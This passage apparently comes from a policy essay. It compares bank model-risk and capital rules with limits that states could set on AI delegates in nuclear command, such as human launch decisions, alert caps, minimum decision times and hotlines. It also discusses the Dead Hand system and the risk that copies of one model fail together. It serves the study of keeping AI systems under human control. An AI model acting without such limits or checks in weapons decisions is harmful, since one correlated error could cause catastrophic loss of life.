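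Some of the guidance would be useful to a government using a delegate. It recommends further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose, and it warns that several models can fail together if they share assumptions or data. Arland's government needed the advice about new purposes when it gave its delegate a new task.

However, the new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the kinds most relevant to AI delegates, because they are new and changing quickly. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators plan to ask banks how they use such systems.

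### The American rules in December 2026

The March proposals were close to final in early December, and the Federal Reserve's board was due to vote on them on December 10 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). In a memo, Federal Reserve staff estimated that the proposals and the changes to the stress tests would together reduce the largest banks' main capital requirement by 4.8% (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*). The abandoned 2023 version would have raised requirements by 16% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

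This loosening is modest compared with the earlier increase in capital. Aiken and colleagues report that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis. The loosening is also uneven. In the figures Debevoise reproduces, capital for traditional lending falls by about 11% while capital for trading rises by 9%.

A limit that doesn't depend on the model, such as a leverage ratio, still depends on people continuing to support it. A leverage ratio doesn't change when measured risk falls, but officials can change it after a long period without a crisis. The staff memo gives other reasons for the loosening, including the claim that the rules are excessive for mortgages and other ordinary lending.

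### What a state could use

A state could also set limits that stay the same however good its delegate's record is. None of the five below requires estimating the delegate's failure rate.

| Limit | Who would enforce it | Could a rival verify it? | Advantage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision on nuclear launch | Each government, through its launch procedures | Hardly | Threats that seem automatic, and assured retaliation if the leaders are dead |
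| Cap on alert levels | Each government, perhaps under a treaty | Partly, since satellites can see bombers but not the orders given to missile crews | Fast response to a surprise attack |
| Minimum decision time | Each government, perhaps with a delay built into the equipment | Hardly | The chance to fire before an attack lands |
| Limit on the force one system can direct | The armed forces | Hardly | Speed and coordination |
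| Hotline | Both governments, by answering it | Yes, with test messages | Very little |

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement contained no means of verification. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that such agreements need to turn the broad principle into working safeguards.

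The Soviet Dead Hand system shows how much the principle leaves open. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system would pass launch authority to a lower-ranking official if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. A human would still have made the final decision, but with very little information beyond the machine's conclusion. A president with four minutes to decide and only one delegate's assessment would be in a similar position.

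The pledge also has a drawback. Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. When the threat was automated, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. A survey can't show what a government would do in a real crisis, but the result suggests why a state might want to break the pledge, or to let others think it had.

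A cap on alert levels is the closest equivalent of a leverage ratio, and the small model in the discussion of exposure gives a rough idea of what a state would lose or gain by adopting one. Suppose the delegate's true failure rate is 0.5% and the cap holds the state's exposure at 1. If the state estimates the rate correctly and would otherwise have doubled its exposure, the cap leaves it 0.19B worse off, where B is the model's unit of benefit. If it believes the rate is 0.1% and would otherwise have raised its exposure tenfold, the cap leaves it 2.2B better off. The cap is therefore worthwhile if the state thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that it is underestimating the rate in this way. This holds even if the rival accepts no cap, provided that the rival doesn't exploit the state's cap.

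States have sometimes accepted such limits without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, and the Soviet Union soon took similar steps. But the Cold War was ending, so neither side gave up much that it expected to need. A cap on alert levels also has the same weakness as a flat leverage ratio, because a state can take its risks elsewhere, such as through cyberattacks or public promises.

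A minimum decision time would also restrict deployments. With Bestrian missiles four minutes away, Arland can't wait two hours for its analysts and still defend its aircraft by firing first. It has to risk losing the aircraft or base them elsewhere. The limit is therefore most useful if a government adopts it before deciding where to put its forces.

Commanders tend to resist rules that check their own orders, such as requiring a second person to approve an attack. Limits on how much force one AI system can direct are easier for armed forces to accept because, as Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, they protect commanders from hackers and faulty AI. Dividing the force among several systems helps only if the systems fail independently. If ten copies of one model each control a tenth of a state's missiles, the same mistake could still launch all of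 them.

A hotline increases a state's ability to correct a mistake, which is part of its equity in the sense used earlier, but does not impose a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline is cheap and easy to verify, but too slow for a decision like the one Arland's commander faced.

### Limits without a regulator

A bank supervisor can inspect a bank's records, penalize it and apply the same rule to its competitors. The shared rule matters because a bank that takes less risk than its competitors may lose business to them. A cautious state may likewise lose influence to a less cautious rival. Torges warns that once one military automates, its adversaries may feel forced to follow.

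No authority can enforce such a limit on rival states. A legislature or a court may enforce one on its own government, but it can't make the rival comply. Inspecting AI delegates is also harder than counting missiles, because a government can change a delegate's software or its authority to fire as soon as the inspectors leave. Even the agreements on counting missiles have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired.

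The Basel standards are a closer precedent than the rules inside any one country, because the Basel Committee can't force governments to adopt them. The United States is departing from the standard on trading risk, and a Mondaq article says other countries might loosen their own rules in response. Yet governments have largely kept to a common framework since 1988. This is easier because large banks publish their capital ratios, so foreign regulators can see how much capital they hold. By contrast, governments keep secret their launch procedures and how much authority their military AI systems have.
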